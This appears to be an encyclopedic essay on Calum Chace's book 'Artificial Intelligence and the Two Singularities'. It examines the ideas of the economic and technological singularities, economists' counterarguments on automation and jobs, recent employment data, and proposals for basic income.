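# Calum Chace's "Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities"

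## The book and its two singularities

*Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities* is a book by the English writer Calum Chace about where artificial intelligence (AI) may lead in this century. Chapman & Hall/CRC, an imprint of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, published it on 26 April 2018. Chace argues that two upheavals lie ahead. At the "economic singularity", machines do paid work better, faster and more cheaply than people, and most people can no longer earn a living. At the "technological singularity", machines become superintelligent, meaning much more intelligent than any human, and change becomes too fast and too large for unaided humans to foresee. Chace thinks humanity can come through both well if it prepares.

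Chace, born in 1959, spent about thirty years in business as a marketer, strategy consultant and chief executive. He left in 2012 to write and speak about AI, and in 2024 he co-founded Conscium, an AI safety company. He writes for general readers, but an academic publisher released this book, and he noted with regret when announcing it that it was priced like an academic book.

The publisher's page lists seventeen chapters in three sections. Chapters 1 to 5 cover the history of AI, what it could do by 2018, exponential improvement and the AI of the near future. Chapters 6 to 11 cover the technological singularity. They discuss how engineers might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), when the first one might arrive, how it might become a superintelligence, and how people could keep it friendly. An AGI is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks an adult human can.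 Chapters 12 to 17 cover the economic singularity, which Chace expects to happen before the technological one. They discuss the history of automation, the question "Is it different this time?", four scenarios and an "un-forecast", Chace's word for a short story about the future meant to help with planning.

Chace had already paired the two singularities in *Surviving AI* (2015) and then in *Two Singularities* (Chace, 2015), a short essay for a technology blog dated 3 September. The essay introduced the economic singularity as a companion to the technological one, which his readers already knew. A year later he devoted a separate book to it, *The Economic Singularity*. The 2018 volume merges and updates the two earlier books and gives each singularity six chapters, with most of the expansion on the economic side.

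### What the word means

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well behaved. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder explains the standard cases in *What is a singularity?* (2014), on the blog Backreaction. The function 1/x goes to infinity as x approaches zero. Mathematicians call this a pole, and it causes little trouble because multiplying the function by x removes it. An "essential" singularity cannot be removed by any such multiplication. Hossenfelder's example is exp(−1/x). As x falls towards zero, the function and all its derivatives shrink to zero. Mathematicians can normally use the derivatives at a point to work out how the curve continues, but that doesn't work here because they are all zero.

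Physics has singularities too. According to general relativity, the curvature of space-time becomes infinite at the centre of a black hole, and paths through space-time end there. This singularity is distinct from the event horizon, the boundary around the black hole. Nothing that crosses the horizon can get back out, but crossing it has no other special effect on a traveller.

The word "singularity" entered discussion of human affairs through the mathematician John von Neumann. In the memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam was paraphrasing, so the phrase may not be von Neumann's own. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later gave the idea a definite cause. For Vinge (1993), in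 *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which "our old models must be discarded". Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the term to a mass readership. In *The Singularity Is Near*, as the Kurzweil Library reproduces it, he concedes that growth rates will stay mathematically finite, but expects them to be so extreme that history will appear to rupture.

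Hossenfelder writes that none of the many definitions of the technological singularity has anything to do with a real singularity, and that people who compare it to an event horizon because nobody can see past it have confused a black hole's horizon with its singularity. Chace made the same comparison a year later, writing in the 2015 essay of an event horizon beyond which the future cannot be known. Hossenfelder does concede that it is hard to see how anyone could predict what an AI will do without something more powerful than that AI.

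The criticism undermines Chace's metaphor but little else, because he also uses "singularity" in a looser sense that does not depend on black holes. The publisher's summary of the 2018 book describes singularities as points at which conditions are so extreme that "the normal rules break down". In this sense, a singularity is a point after which people can no longer rely on some regularity they had depended on. The future need not be wholly unpredictable, so this sense is compatible with the four scenarios Chace goes on to write about it.

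### Why the loss of paid work gets the same name

The economic singularity would break the rule that most adults sell their labour and live on the proceeds. Economists call the loss of jobs to machines technological unemployment, and Chace argues that it would be widespread and lasting. In his 1993 paper, Vinge had already expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, and he listed "true" technological unemployment among the signs that the singularity was near. Chace treats this unemployment as a separate event, with its own date and remedies, that could happen before superintelligence.

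In the 2015 essay, Chace justifies the name "singularity" by arguing that an income for the jobless would not be enough to restore normality. He imagines a world in which most people live on state payments while a small minority owns most of the wealth and carries on all the economic activity. That minority would be tempted to use the technology available by then to separate itself from everyone else mentally and physically as well as financially. Chace borrows the historian Yuval Harari's labels for the two classes, the gods and the useless. He believes that capitalism and liberal democracy have served people very well for two centuries, but he doubts that they would continue to do so after automation. He cannot see what should replace them or how anyone would get there without turmoil. He uses "singularity" to describe this ignorance about the successor system more than the unemployment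 itself. Chace (2016) repeats in *The Economic Singularity*, a blog post that introduced the book of the same name, that a new economy is probably necessary and that nobody has begun to sketch it.

Descriptions of the economic singularity differ on how many people must become unemployable. In the 2018 summary, machines make "many of us" unemployable, while the 2016 post refers to "most humans". Chace (2025), writing in *Forbes*, defines the economic singularity as the moment when no jobs remain for "the vast majority of humans". An economy in which a quarter of adults could find no work would be in deep trouble and would satisfy the first wording, yet three-quarters of its adults would still be employable. The argument that the whole system needs replacing fits the stronger wordings. Across his work as a whole, Chace means "most people".

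The technological singularity is also placed at two different points. The publisher's summary dates it from when machine intelligence reaches and then surpasses that of an adult human. In the 2015 essay, Chace puts it later, when the first AGI becomes a superintelligence and changes the planet too fast for unenhanced people to comprehend. The difference would matter if getting from the first point to the second took decades, but hardly at all if it took days.

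### Who coined "economic singularity"

In the *Forbes* article, Chace says that he coined the term "a decade ago". Others also credit him, including the futurist David Wood in *disbelieve accept resist steer simplify or enhance* (2024), on dw2blog. The Chinese economist Cai Fang has recently adopted the term too, but *The Economic Singularity* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter post about Cai's argument, attributes it to the American writer Steven Hill. The Yale economist William Nordhaus used it in the title of a paper in the same year that Chace first used it.

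Chace, William Nordhaus and Steven Hill arrived at the phrase "economic singularity" within about three months of one another in 2015, almost certainly without copying. Chace's *Surviving AI* has a listed publication date of 29 July. *Preparing for Economic Singularity* (2018), by the payroll company ADP, quotes the book's definition, in which AI leaves most people "unemployed, and indeed unemployable". ADP does not specify an edition, but Chace's essay of 3 September 2015 presents the two singularities as the argument of his new book, so the idea, and very probably the phrase, was in the first edition. Nordhaus dated his paper 1 September, and Hill's website was announcing his book that summer for October. Chace's date is the earliest by a few weeks, which supports his claim to have coined the term for his own meaning, though Hill may have used it earlier in an article, or someone else may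 have used it first.

The three did not mean the same thing. Hill's *Raw Deal* is about the gig economy, in which companies such as Uber replace employees with freelancers. The newspaper columnist Thomas Lee, in praise that Hill's publisher reprints, explains Hill's economic singularity as a tipping point in the concentration of wealth, at which the economy implodes because the 99 per cent cannot afford what the 1 per cent has to sell. In Hill's account the trouble starts with who holds the money and automation makes it worse, while in Chace's it starts with what machines can do.

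Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses "singularity" for a boundary after which rapid improvement in computing makes the whole economy grow faster and faster. His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", and the outcome depends on how easily one can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below one, labour remains a bottleneck, and better computers eventually make no difference to growth. If it is above one, information capital takes over a growing share of production, until the economy consists, in effect, of information capital producing more information capital. Suppose this capital improves at a rate *h* each year and people save a fraction *s* of output. Output then grows at roughly *h* + *s*(*Y*/*K*), where *Y*/*K* is output per unit of capital. Since *Y*/*K* itself keeps rising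 at the rate *h*, the growth rate rises without limit.

To check the algebra, Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and a 10 per cent annual improvement in capital. Growth became extremely rapid after about 70 years, and by year 80 wages were rising at 200 per cent a year. Capital received nearly all income, but total income had grown so much that labour's small share was still enormous. He then looked for signs of this in American data and concluded that the singularity was not near. Productivity growth had not picked up. Capital's share of income was rising, but at its pace since 2000 it would not reach 80 per cent until around 2100. In the simulation, that is the level at which growth passes 20 per cent a year. In his revised version, Nordhaus (2017) reached the same conclusion but tightened the definition, so that unbounded growth can come only from substitution in production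 and never from a shift in what consumers buy.

Workers in Nordhaus's economic singularity grow extremely rich, while most workers in Chace's have nothing left to sell. Nordhaus's finding that his singularity was far off therefore does not directly refute Chace, and a growth explosion would not by itself prove Chace right. Nordhaus's sense of the term is also older. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, discussed explosive economic growth under the name of a singularity seventeen years before Nordhaus.

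### The exponential premise

Both halves of Chace's case rest on the claim that AI improves exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. According to the publisher's summary, this exponential improvement causes both singularities. Chace likes to explain it with the example of a football stadium. In the version in *The Four Cs*, a 2023 blog post, the referee places one drop of water on the pitch of a watertight stadium, two drops a minute later, four a minute after that, and so on. The stadium is full at minute 49.

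After *n* minutes the referee has placed 2^(*n*+1) − 1 drops, or about 1.1 quadrillion at minute 49, when the stadium is full. The size of the drops and the stadium affects the exact minute but not the proportions. The stadium is half full at minute 48, a quarter full at 47, an eighth at 46 and a sixteenth at 45 (6.25 per cent, though Chace says 7). At minute 39 the water fills about a thousandth of the space. Spectators in the back row who judge by what they can see therefore have no reason to worry until minute 45, four minutes before they drown.

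The stadium example is hard to fault as a lesson about human intuition, but it is a weaker guide to singularities, because an exponential curve does not contain one. The curve is finite at every moment, and each doubling looks just like the last. Minute 49 is special only because of the height of the stands. Chace's argument therefore requires both that the doubling continues and that it can reach a level at which machines overtake most people at paid work. He uses the stadium to illustrate continued doubling, but assumes that such a level exists within its reach.

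In an interview with the Mixed Migration Review (2019), a year after the book, Chace said he expected machines to be well over 100 times faster within a decade and a million times faster in 30 years. Both figures amount to a doubling about every 18 months. This forecast has some historical support, since Nordhaus calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2012. By 2025 Chace was describing progress as faster than exponential, arguing that better algorithms multiply the gains from better hardware.

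Computing speed, however, is only an input. Chace argues in the 2023 post that an AI's abilities depend largely on its computing power and the quantity of its training data. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much ability each doubling adds or how much a particular job requires. The economist Nordhaus adds that production also needs labour, energy and materials, and that consumers "cannot eat the electronic output" of their phones, so even spectacular progress in computing need not transform the wider economy.

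### Reception

The most favourable comments on the 2018 book appear on its publisher's page. Stuart Russell, professor of computer science at Berkeley, wrote there that Chace's principal argument "seems to be correct" and that societies must prepare now for the economic singularity or face serious disruption. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden called the book provocative, timely and highly readable, but she made a weaker claim than Russell, saying only that the potential economic changes deserve hard thought. Such comments are endorsements, which a publisher prints because they are favourable, though Chace calls them reviews in his announcement. Another endorser, Daniel Hulme, later became chief executive of Conscium.

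The easily found independent reviews are of the earlier books, and they are less favorable. A reader at sive.rs rated *Surviving AI* six out of ten and called it a good overview for someone who knows nothing about the subject. The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the 2016 book in *On Economic Singularity*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He complained that Chace relied mainly on impressive demonstrations of new technology, as forecasters had in every earlier automation boom.

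## Will machines leave most people without paid work?

Chace's argument for technological unemployment has three premises, which Hanson quotes from the 2016 book in his review. The first is that machines can do the mental and manual tasks that make up people's jobs. The second is that they are matching or overtaking people at handling images and natural language. The third is that they are improving exponentially, at a rate that may slow a little but will stay very fast. Chace wrote that anyone who accepts all three must accept that automation could, within a few decades, leave a large minority of people, perhaps a majority, unable to find paid work.

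The argument depends mostly on the premise about images and language. Most people in rich countries work in services, and as Chace pointed out in his 2016 post, they rely on recognising things, listening and talking for a living. Earlier machines mostly replaced physical work, and the workers they displaced could move to mental work. If machines now replace mental work as well, it is hard to see what work people would move to next.

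Chace (2025) offers horses as a precedent for machines replacing human workers. The United States had 22 million working horses in 1915 and has two million horses today. Horses were employed only for their muscle power, and engines supplied it more cheaply. Self-driving vehicles are the early warning that the same could happen to people, since driving is a whole occupation and depends more on perception and judgement than on strength. Chace lists driving first among the jobs that machines already do unaided in some settings.

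### The economists' reply

Economists answer that automation creates demand for labour as well as destroying it. A firm that automates a task needs fewer workers for each unit it makes, but its prices fall, it sells more, and it may hire more people as a result. Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, gives the example of the power loom, which cut the labour needed to make a yard of cloth but made cloth so cheap that employment in textiles rose for decades. Once people had enough cloth, further automation did reduce those jobs, but by then customers were spending the money they saved on other things. In 1929 most American consumer spending went on goods, while today about two-thirds goes on services, where workers receive a larger share of each dollar.

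Economists also expect people to keep the parts of a job that machines do badly, usually those that need creativity or empathy. Chace replied in 2016 that few people are especially creative at work, that machines can also combine ideas in new ways, and that machines can fake empathy well enough for many purposes. He cited Paro, a robotic baby seal that many patients adore.

Economists often accuse people who fear automation of the lump of labour fallacy, the mistake of assuming that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. Chace accepts that the amount of work can grow, but replies that the new jobs need not go to humans. He is right that the economists' objection concerns only how much work there will be, not who will do it. To show that people will do some of it, economists need a further argument, and they usually appeal to comparative advantage.

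Suppose one AI can do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, to use the figures in Tabarrok's *What About The Horses?* (2025). An hour the AI spends on economics replaces two hours of human work, while an hour it spends on software replaces 1,000. It therefore makes sense to leave the economics to people, even though the AI is better at both. Horses had no task where engines' advantage was smaller, because engines were roughly 100 times better at everything a horse could do. Horses also could not drive tractors, whereas people can use new technology to produce more.

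This protects human work only while AI time is scarce. If anyone can run another copy cheaply, the software an AI would otherwise have written is worth little, and an economist can charge no more than half the cost of running an AI. Tabarrok concedes that automation could push down the price of what people make faster than their output rises, as happened to horses when transport and food became cheap. He would worry most if AI's general intelligence stalled while robotics advanced rapidly. That could produce fairly expensive robots with human-like abilities, which would replace many workers without making society much richer.

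Albrecht answers the horse comparison by arguing that humans would lose their work as horses did only if no dollar that anyone spends reached a human worker at any point in the supply chain. He supposes that AI automates 85 per cent of the economy and that the rest, such as elder care and skilled trades, still pays 30 per cent of its revenue to workers. Workers would then receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent, of all spending.

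Chace predicts only that most people will be unable to earn a living, which could easily happen even if workers still received 4.5 per cent of income. If they receive about 60 per cent now, the economy would have to grow about thirteenfold just to keep total pay where it is, and a few famous performers might collect much of that pay.

In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), the economist Philip Trammell asks whether a taste for human-made things could do better than that, and begins with a case where it does. Let *K* be the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human services, and let a consumer's satisfaction be 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)). Machine goods can supply up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. Prices are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit brings, so spending on machine goods is proportional to 10*K*e^(−*K*)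 and spending on human services to *L*e^(−*L*). With *L* fixed at 1, workers receive 9 per cent of spending when *K* is 1, 52 per cent when *K* is 5 and 99 per cent when *K* is 10. Their share rises because machine goods become so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing, while human services such as live concerts stay scarce.

Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero, partly because human services take up the customer's time. Let *L* now be the fraction of a person's time spent on them and *N* the quality of what machines offer instead. Satisfaction becomes (1 − *L*)*N*(1 − e^(−*K*)) + *L*. Once *N*(1 − e^(−*K*)) exceeds 1, an hour with a human performer gives less enjoyment than an hour with the machine alternative, so people would turn down even a free ticket. Wages might still rise in absolute terms, though Trammell thinks they could also fall to zero.

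Consumers today prefer machines for some services and people for others. Trammell notes that many passengers already prefer a driverless Waymo taxi to an Uber with a driver. But Starbucks automated much of its coffee-making and then changed course. According to MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026), the company's managers concluded that customers valued hospitality, and they are now hiring more baristas per café. Coffee is about as easy to automate as any product, so this is real evidence for the economists' view, but it is one company's decision, made when machines cannot yet offer much hospitality.

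### Hanson on timing

Hanson does not dispute that machines will eventually put most people out of work, but he objects that Chace's three premises could have been true for centuries. It has long been possible in principle to automate tasks, and technology has long been approaching human ability exponentially, so mass unemployment may still be centuries away. He adds that exponential progress is consistent with a steady rate of job loss.

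How suddenly machines displace workers depends on how jobs are distributed by the computing power needed to automate them, and Chace's premises leave that open. Suppose computing power doubles every 18 months. If jobs are spread evenly over 100 doublings, each doubling automates 1 per cent of them, so the process takes 150 years and no decade is much worse than another. If most jobs instead fall within five doublings of each other, very little happens until machines reach that range, and then most work disappears in under eight years.

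Chace's predicted dates have been fairly consistent. In 2016 he expected most people to become unemployable in "the next few decades", and he found it hard to imagine humans still doing most manual jobs in factories and warehouses a couple of decades from then. In 2025 he called 2040 "a very reasonable possibility" for mass unemployability. The leaders of the big AI companies had suggested it could happen this decade, but he thought that was too soon because people and organisations are slow to change.

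### Does new work appear?

Chace argued in 2016 that American labour statistics do not support the claim, often made by economists, that displaced workers will move into occupations nobody can yet imagine. By his count, 80 per cent of today's official job categories existed in 1900, and 90 per cent of Americans work in jobs that existed then.

*New Frontiers* (2024), by the economist David Autor and colleagues, estimates that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles had appeared since 1940. The estimate comes from comparing successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles. Both this figure and Chace's could be right, though they seem to conflict, because Chace counts broad occupations and Autor's team counted specialities within them. For example, an electrician who installs solar panels has an old job by Chace's measure and a new one by Autor's.

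The finer measure is the better guide to how work changes, since a new speciality needs new skills even if the occupation keeps its name. Chace's figure also supports his argument less than he supposes. If 90 per cent of Americans work in occupations that existed in 1900, then most of the people who left the farms must have moved into existing occupations that had room to grow. Workers displaced by AI might do the same, even if no new occupations such as dream wrangler appear. Neither measure can show whether machines will take up new specialities before people do.

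### The bet on common sense

In May 2015 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that machines would show common sense within a decade. Chace quoted this in the 2016 book and found it hard to believe that such progress would not have a profound effect on the job market. Hanson offered to bet $5,000 against Chace's $100 that machines would not show common sense by 23 July 2026. Chace accepted, as he records in *common-sense, Einstein*. The futurist David Wood was to be the judge, but he does not appear to have published a ruling.

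The two men chose not to define common sense, but Chace described it as a mental model of the world for predicting what an action will cause. He borrowed a test from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. People know that if someone throws a chair from a stage into the audience, those below will put up their hands and some may be hurt and upset. Current language models handle that question easily. By Chace's description, he should win, although Hanson's original offer was about "full human level" common sense, which is much harder.

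Recent tests suggest that machines still fall short of the harder standard. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, built from seed questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, they averaged 85.8 per cent. The exam measures reliability more than common sense, since only 16 of its questions deal with commonsense and physical reasoning. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

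Models also struggled with pictures in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning. The paper classifies 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 tasks, a failure rate of about two in three if each model attempted each task once. Misperception caused 53 per cent of the failures. Another 41 per cent came from failing to infer what the picture only implied, and this kind of inference is close to what Chace meant by common sense.

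Unreliability of this kind helps explain why capable machines have not replaced more people. Albrecht points out that in surgery or aviation one failure can destroy the value of everything done correctly, so what matters is the cost of each job done properly. A cheap system that needs a person to check its work may save little. Chace was broadly right about how far AI would come by 2026, but AI that capable has affected employment much less than he expected.

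### What has happened to jobs so far

The clearest signs of harm are among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses ADP's monthly payroll records up to September 2025. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed work, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI automates tasks rather than assists people, and they remained when technology firms were excluded.

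Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same damage in unemployment. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, for June to August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Adding people who want a job but have stopped looking, whom the official rate leaves out, raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

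These results are compatible, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop instead lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) likewise suggests that AI's effects may be showing up as slower hiring. American unemployment was low in September 2026, at 4.2 per cent, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026), employers added only 29,000 jobs that month.

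Few people report losing a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, carried out for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon in the summer of 2026. About 3 per cent said that they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 per cent said that they had got a job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data. Those percentages represent only about 38 and 75 people, so the ratio is imprecise, but for now people are filling at least some of the jobs that AI creates. A survey like this cannot detect vacancies that employers never advertised.

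Layoff figures are also small. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts attributed to AI since May 2023, an average of about 5,000 a month. October's figure was only about 1,200. Goldman strategist Sarah Dong nonetheless sees the effect becoming more visible, with marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology hit hardest. The attributions deserve some caution, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or keep quiet about AI when it is the real cause.

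### The avalanche

None of this weakens Chace's current view much, because he no longer expects unemployment to rise gradually. The 2016 book described more and more people losing their jobs, but in the 2025 article he calls it a misapprehension that automation will remove one profession after another and leave a growing pool of unemployed people. He now argues that this picture commits the lump of labour fallacy. As long as machines cannot do some kinds of paid work, he says, demand will expand and almost everyone will have a job, though people will have to change jobs faster and faster. When machines can do the last of the human-only jobs, he expects an "avalanche" to take society from full employment to full unemployment very quickly.

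The avalanche is the bunched version of the model above, with workers moving up the ranking ahead of the machines. Under this version, Chace predicts today's low unemployment just as his critics do, so it can't show who is right. This also makes his theory harder to refute, and critics could fairly complain that his forecast of mass unemployment is compatible with any level of employment until mass unemployment happens.

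Other evidence could help show which side is right. Tabarrok's argument depends on machines being far better at some tasks than at others. If the gaps narrow, so that AI is about as good at nursing and plumbing as at programming, people will be running out of other kinds of work to move to, even while nearly all of them still have jobs. If the gaps persist through several more generations of AI, the economists' case gets stronger. Chace's reply on the lump of labour would be much stronger if firms began giving new kinds of work to machines from the start. So far he has offered that reply mainly as a logical possibility.

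Falling pay may be the earliest warning. Chace's argument implies that displaced workers will find other jobs, but not that the jobs will pay well. As people crowd into the work that machines cannot do, its wages will fall unless customers' spending on it rises enough. If pay in care work and the skilled trades fell while the economy was growing quickly, that would suggest that Albrecht's saved dollar was no longer reaching human workers, whereas rising pay would suggest that it was. If large numbers of displaced workers stayed unemployed for years while plenty of human-only work remained, that would count against Chace's new view but fit his 2016 account, in which unemployment builds up gradually.

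## The scenarios and the proposals for sharing income

If most people could no longer earn a living, society would need another way to provide them with food, housing and everything else they need. Chace devotes three chapters of the 2018 book to this problem. The publisher's contents list gives their titles as "The Challenges", "Four Scenarios" and "Protopian Un-forecast", but does not name the four scenarios. "Protopia" is the writer Kevin Kelly's word for a society that is already good and keeps getting slightly better. Chace also covers the subject in articles and in short stories on his blog, which may differ from the book's scenarios.

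A summary of the 2016 book on the website Aibrary lists five challenges: economic contraction, distribution, allocation, meaning and cohesion. Contraction is the danger that people without wages stop buying, so firms fail however good their machines are. Distribution is the problem of getting money to people who cannot earn it. Allocation concerns things that stay scarce even in a rich economy, such as houses with an ocean view. Meaning is the question of what people would do with their lives, and cohesion is whether a society can hold together when a few people own the machines and everyone else depends on them. Chace finds that most people ask about meaning first, but he thinks income is a much harder problem.

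### Two un-forecasts

In a note under each story, Chace explains that an un-forecast is not a prediction, because predictions are almost always wrong. He wants readers to picture technological unemployment concretely and think through their responses, so that they can react sooner if a dangerous trend begins. Such a story can still be useful after its dates have passed, if each step follows from the one before.

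In the first of these "Future Bites", Chace imagines that by 2025 self-driving vehicles have put almost all of America's five million professional drivers out of work. Most cannot find jobs that pay as well, and they are angry. The government fears unrest, so it guarantees them 80 per cent of their old income for two years. This calms the drivers but enrages other people on welfare, who get much less. Law firms then start laying off thousands of the country's 1.3 million lawyers, whose salaries were far higher, and the government knows it cannot afford the same deal for them. Doctors, journalists and shop workers are the next to lose their jobs.

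The scheme fails more because the government has tied support to former pay than because lawyers earn high salaries. If drivers earned $50,000 a year and lawyers $150,000, which is roughly right for the United States, replacing 80 per cent of their pay would cost $200 billion a year for all the drivers but only $156 billion for all the lawyers, because there are far fewer lawyers. But the government must either give a jobless lawyer $120,000 a year while a jobless cleaner lives on ordinary welfare, or refuse the lawyers what it gave the drivers. Each new occupation then adds to the bill. The story also assumes that little of the wealth the machines create reaches the government as tax.

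Drivers have not lost their jobs on anything like this scale. In *It would be humanity's biggest ever unforced error*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Future Around & Find Out, Chace discussed the failure of self-driving cars to wake people up. The story also shows jobs disappearing one trade at a time, which Chace now thinks is wrong.

Another story describes what Chace elsewhere calls a "Star Trek economy", after the television series. In such an economy, people need no money because energy is free and machines make whatever they want. Unemployment rises sharply in the 2020s, and governments raise welfare payments just fast enough to prevent serious unrest. They reject UBI, a regular cash payment to everyone without a means test or work requirement, because it would send scarce money to people who still have jobs. Instead they introduce the Human Elective Leisure Payment, or HELP, a name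 meant to remove the stigma of welfare. Many recipients have voluntarily given up their jobs to people who need them more.

HELP becomes harder to afford as more people claim it and fewer pay tax. But the machines keep making goods more cheaply, and competition forces firms to pass the savings on to customers. Governments can therefore cut the payments without making anyone poorer. Eventually a car journey costs so little that rental companies rarely bother to collect the fare. The owners keep their machines but cannot exploit their position, because a rival with equally good machines would undercut them.

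All of this depends on competition to bring prices down. Patents, cartels or control of the best AI could keep them high, and competition can't create more land in a popular city. The story allocates the nicest homes by assuming that the people who have them are exceptionally generous and give them up. Falling prices also reduce tax revenue. If prices and tax receipts both halve, HELP is no more affordable than before. It becomes affordable if the quantity of goods grows so much that the government needs only a small share of them for the jobless.

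Competition also undermines Chace's hope that governments can support everyone by taxing the enormous profits of AI companies. In the Star Trek story, those profits hardly exist because competition passes the gains to customers as lower prices. With weak competition, companies would make large profits that governments could tax, but goods would cost more. Either low prices or taxes on large profits could support a jobless population, but governments cannot count on getting the full benefit of both.

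### From basic income to luxury capitalism

Chace has never thought UBI sufficient, though in the 2015 essay he expected even Americans to accept it quickly once it was undeniable that most of them would be unemployable. Publicity on his website for the 2016 book calls the belief that UBI is the solution "only partly correct".

In a blog series that accompanied that book, Chace described how UBI could fail. Austria introduces it alone, the rich move themselves and their assets abroad, and capital controls only partly stop them. Investment collapses, and European rules prevent Austria from turning away the migrants who arrive. The economy fails, and UBI succeeds only later, when governments introduce it worldwide and fund it by taxing the owners of the most advanced AI. Chace assumes here that wealth can move faster than one government can tax it.

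By 2025 Chace objected to both "universal" and "basic" in the name "universal basic income". He argued that a universal payment ignores differences in need, since a single mother with a disabled child needs more than a young person starting out. He also thought a basic payment was too small, because an economy in which machines do all the work should offer much more than subsistence. He still supported massive redistribution from the owners of machines to everyone else. The objection to uniformity is the weaker one, since a government can pay extra for disability or children on top of a UBI. Judging everyone's needs individually would also give officials great power, and in a mid-2026 discussion paper Chace lists corruption and the question of who should make such decisions among the unsolved problems.

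Chace's aim is "fully automated luxury capitalism", a play on the left-wing slogan "fully automated luxury communism". Private owners would keep the machines and pay enough tax to give everyone on the planet a generous income. Chace thinks the tax would be bearable because automation removes the cost of labour, solar power will make energy very cheap and AI will make production more efficient. He points to Spotify, which has made music almost free, and hopes for a "Clothify" and a "Constructify". But music is an easy case, because copying a song uses almost no materials, whereas a house needs bricks and land. Chace concedes in the 2026 paper that land and raw materials will still cost something, and he does not want prices to reach zero, because prices discourage waste.

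The 2026 paper also accepts that UBI is unaffordable in today's economy. Chace cites the economist John Kay, who argued that a basic income is either too low to live on or too expensive to provide. He treats the Covid pandemic as the largest experiment with something like a basic income. Governments paid people who could not work, and the payments succeeded, but they cost trillions of dollars and governments could not have kept them up for much longer.

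American figures support Kay's argument. The Census Bureau counted about 267 million adults in the United States in 2024. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year, about 62 per cent of the $5.2 trillion that the federal government collected in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Yet $12,000 a year is less than the official 2025 poverty guideline of $15,650 for a person living alone. The net cost would be lower, because better-off people would pay back their UBI in higher taxes and the government could drop some existing benefits, but the government would still need a very large tax rise.

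The same payment would be far easier to afford in the economy Chace expects, since it would cost about a tenth of American output today but about 3.5 per cent if output tripled. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests a different rule, in which the payment rises with total output or total capital. Under that rule, the payment would still cost a tenth of output if the economy tripled, but each adult would receive $36,000 a year. This would answer much of Chace's complaint that a basic income is too small, without requiring a new economic system.

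### What a cash trial can show

Chace writes in the 2026 paper that numerous experiments have proved that giving people money generally does them more good than harm. One of the largest American trials supports this only modestly. Eva Vivalt and colleagues described its effects on work in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). They randomly chose 1,000 people from a pool of low-income adults in Texas and Illinois and gave them an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month.

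Those who received the larger sum worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their incomes, excluding the payments, were about $1,500 a year lower. They spent most of the freed time on leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs. A companion study of health found that stress and access to food improved at first, but the gains faded.

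The trial is good evidence about what a modest supplement does for poor people in an economy full of jobs, but much weaker evidence about a jobless society. The recipients could return to work when the money stopped, and nearly everyone around them still worked. The money came from outside their communities, so nobody had to pay higher taxes for it, and there were too few recipients to affect local wages or rents. The drop in working hours matters a great deal for a UBI introduced today, but would hardly matter if machines did all the work.

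### Do the owners need customers?

Chace argues in the 2016 book, as Hanson quotes it, that the fall in demand from the unemployed will eventually outweigh the fall in prices, making economic contraction "pretty much inevitable". Hanson replies that an economy can do fine if average demand is high and growing, even when median demand falls.

Suppose 100 people earn 10 each, for a total of 1,000. Machines then take over most of the work, so that 90 people earn 1 each and the 10 who own the machines earn 291 each. The median income has fallen by 90 per cent, but the total has tripled to 3,000. If the owners spend or invest what they receive, firms have three times as much business, though they sell fewer family cars and more private aircraft, laboratories and machines.

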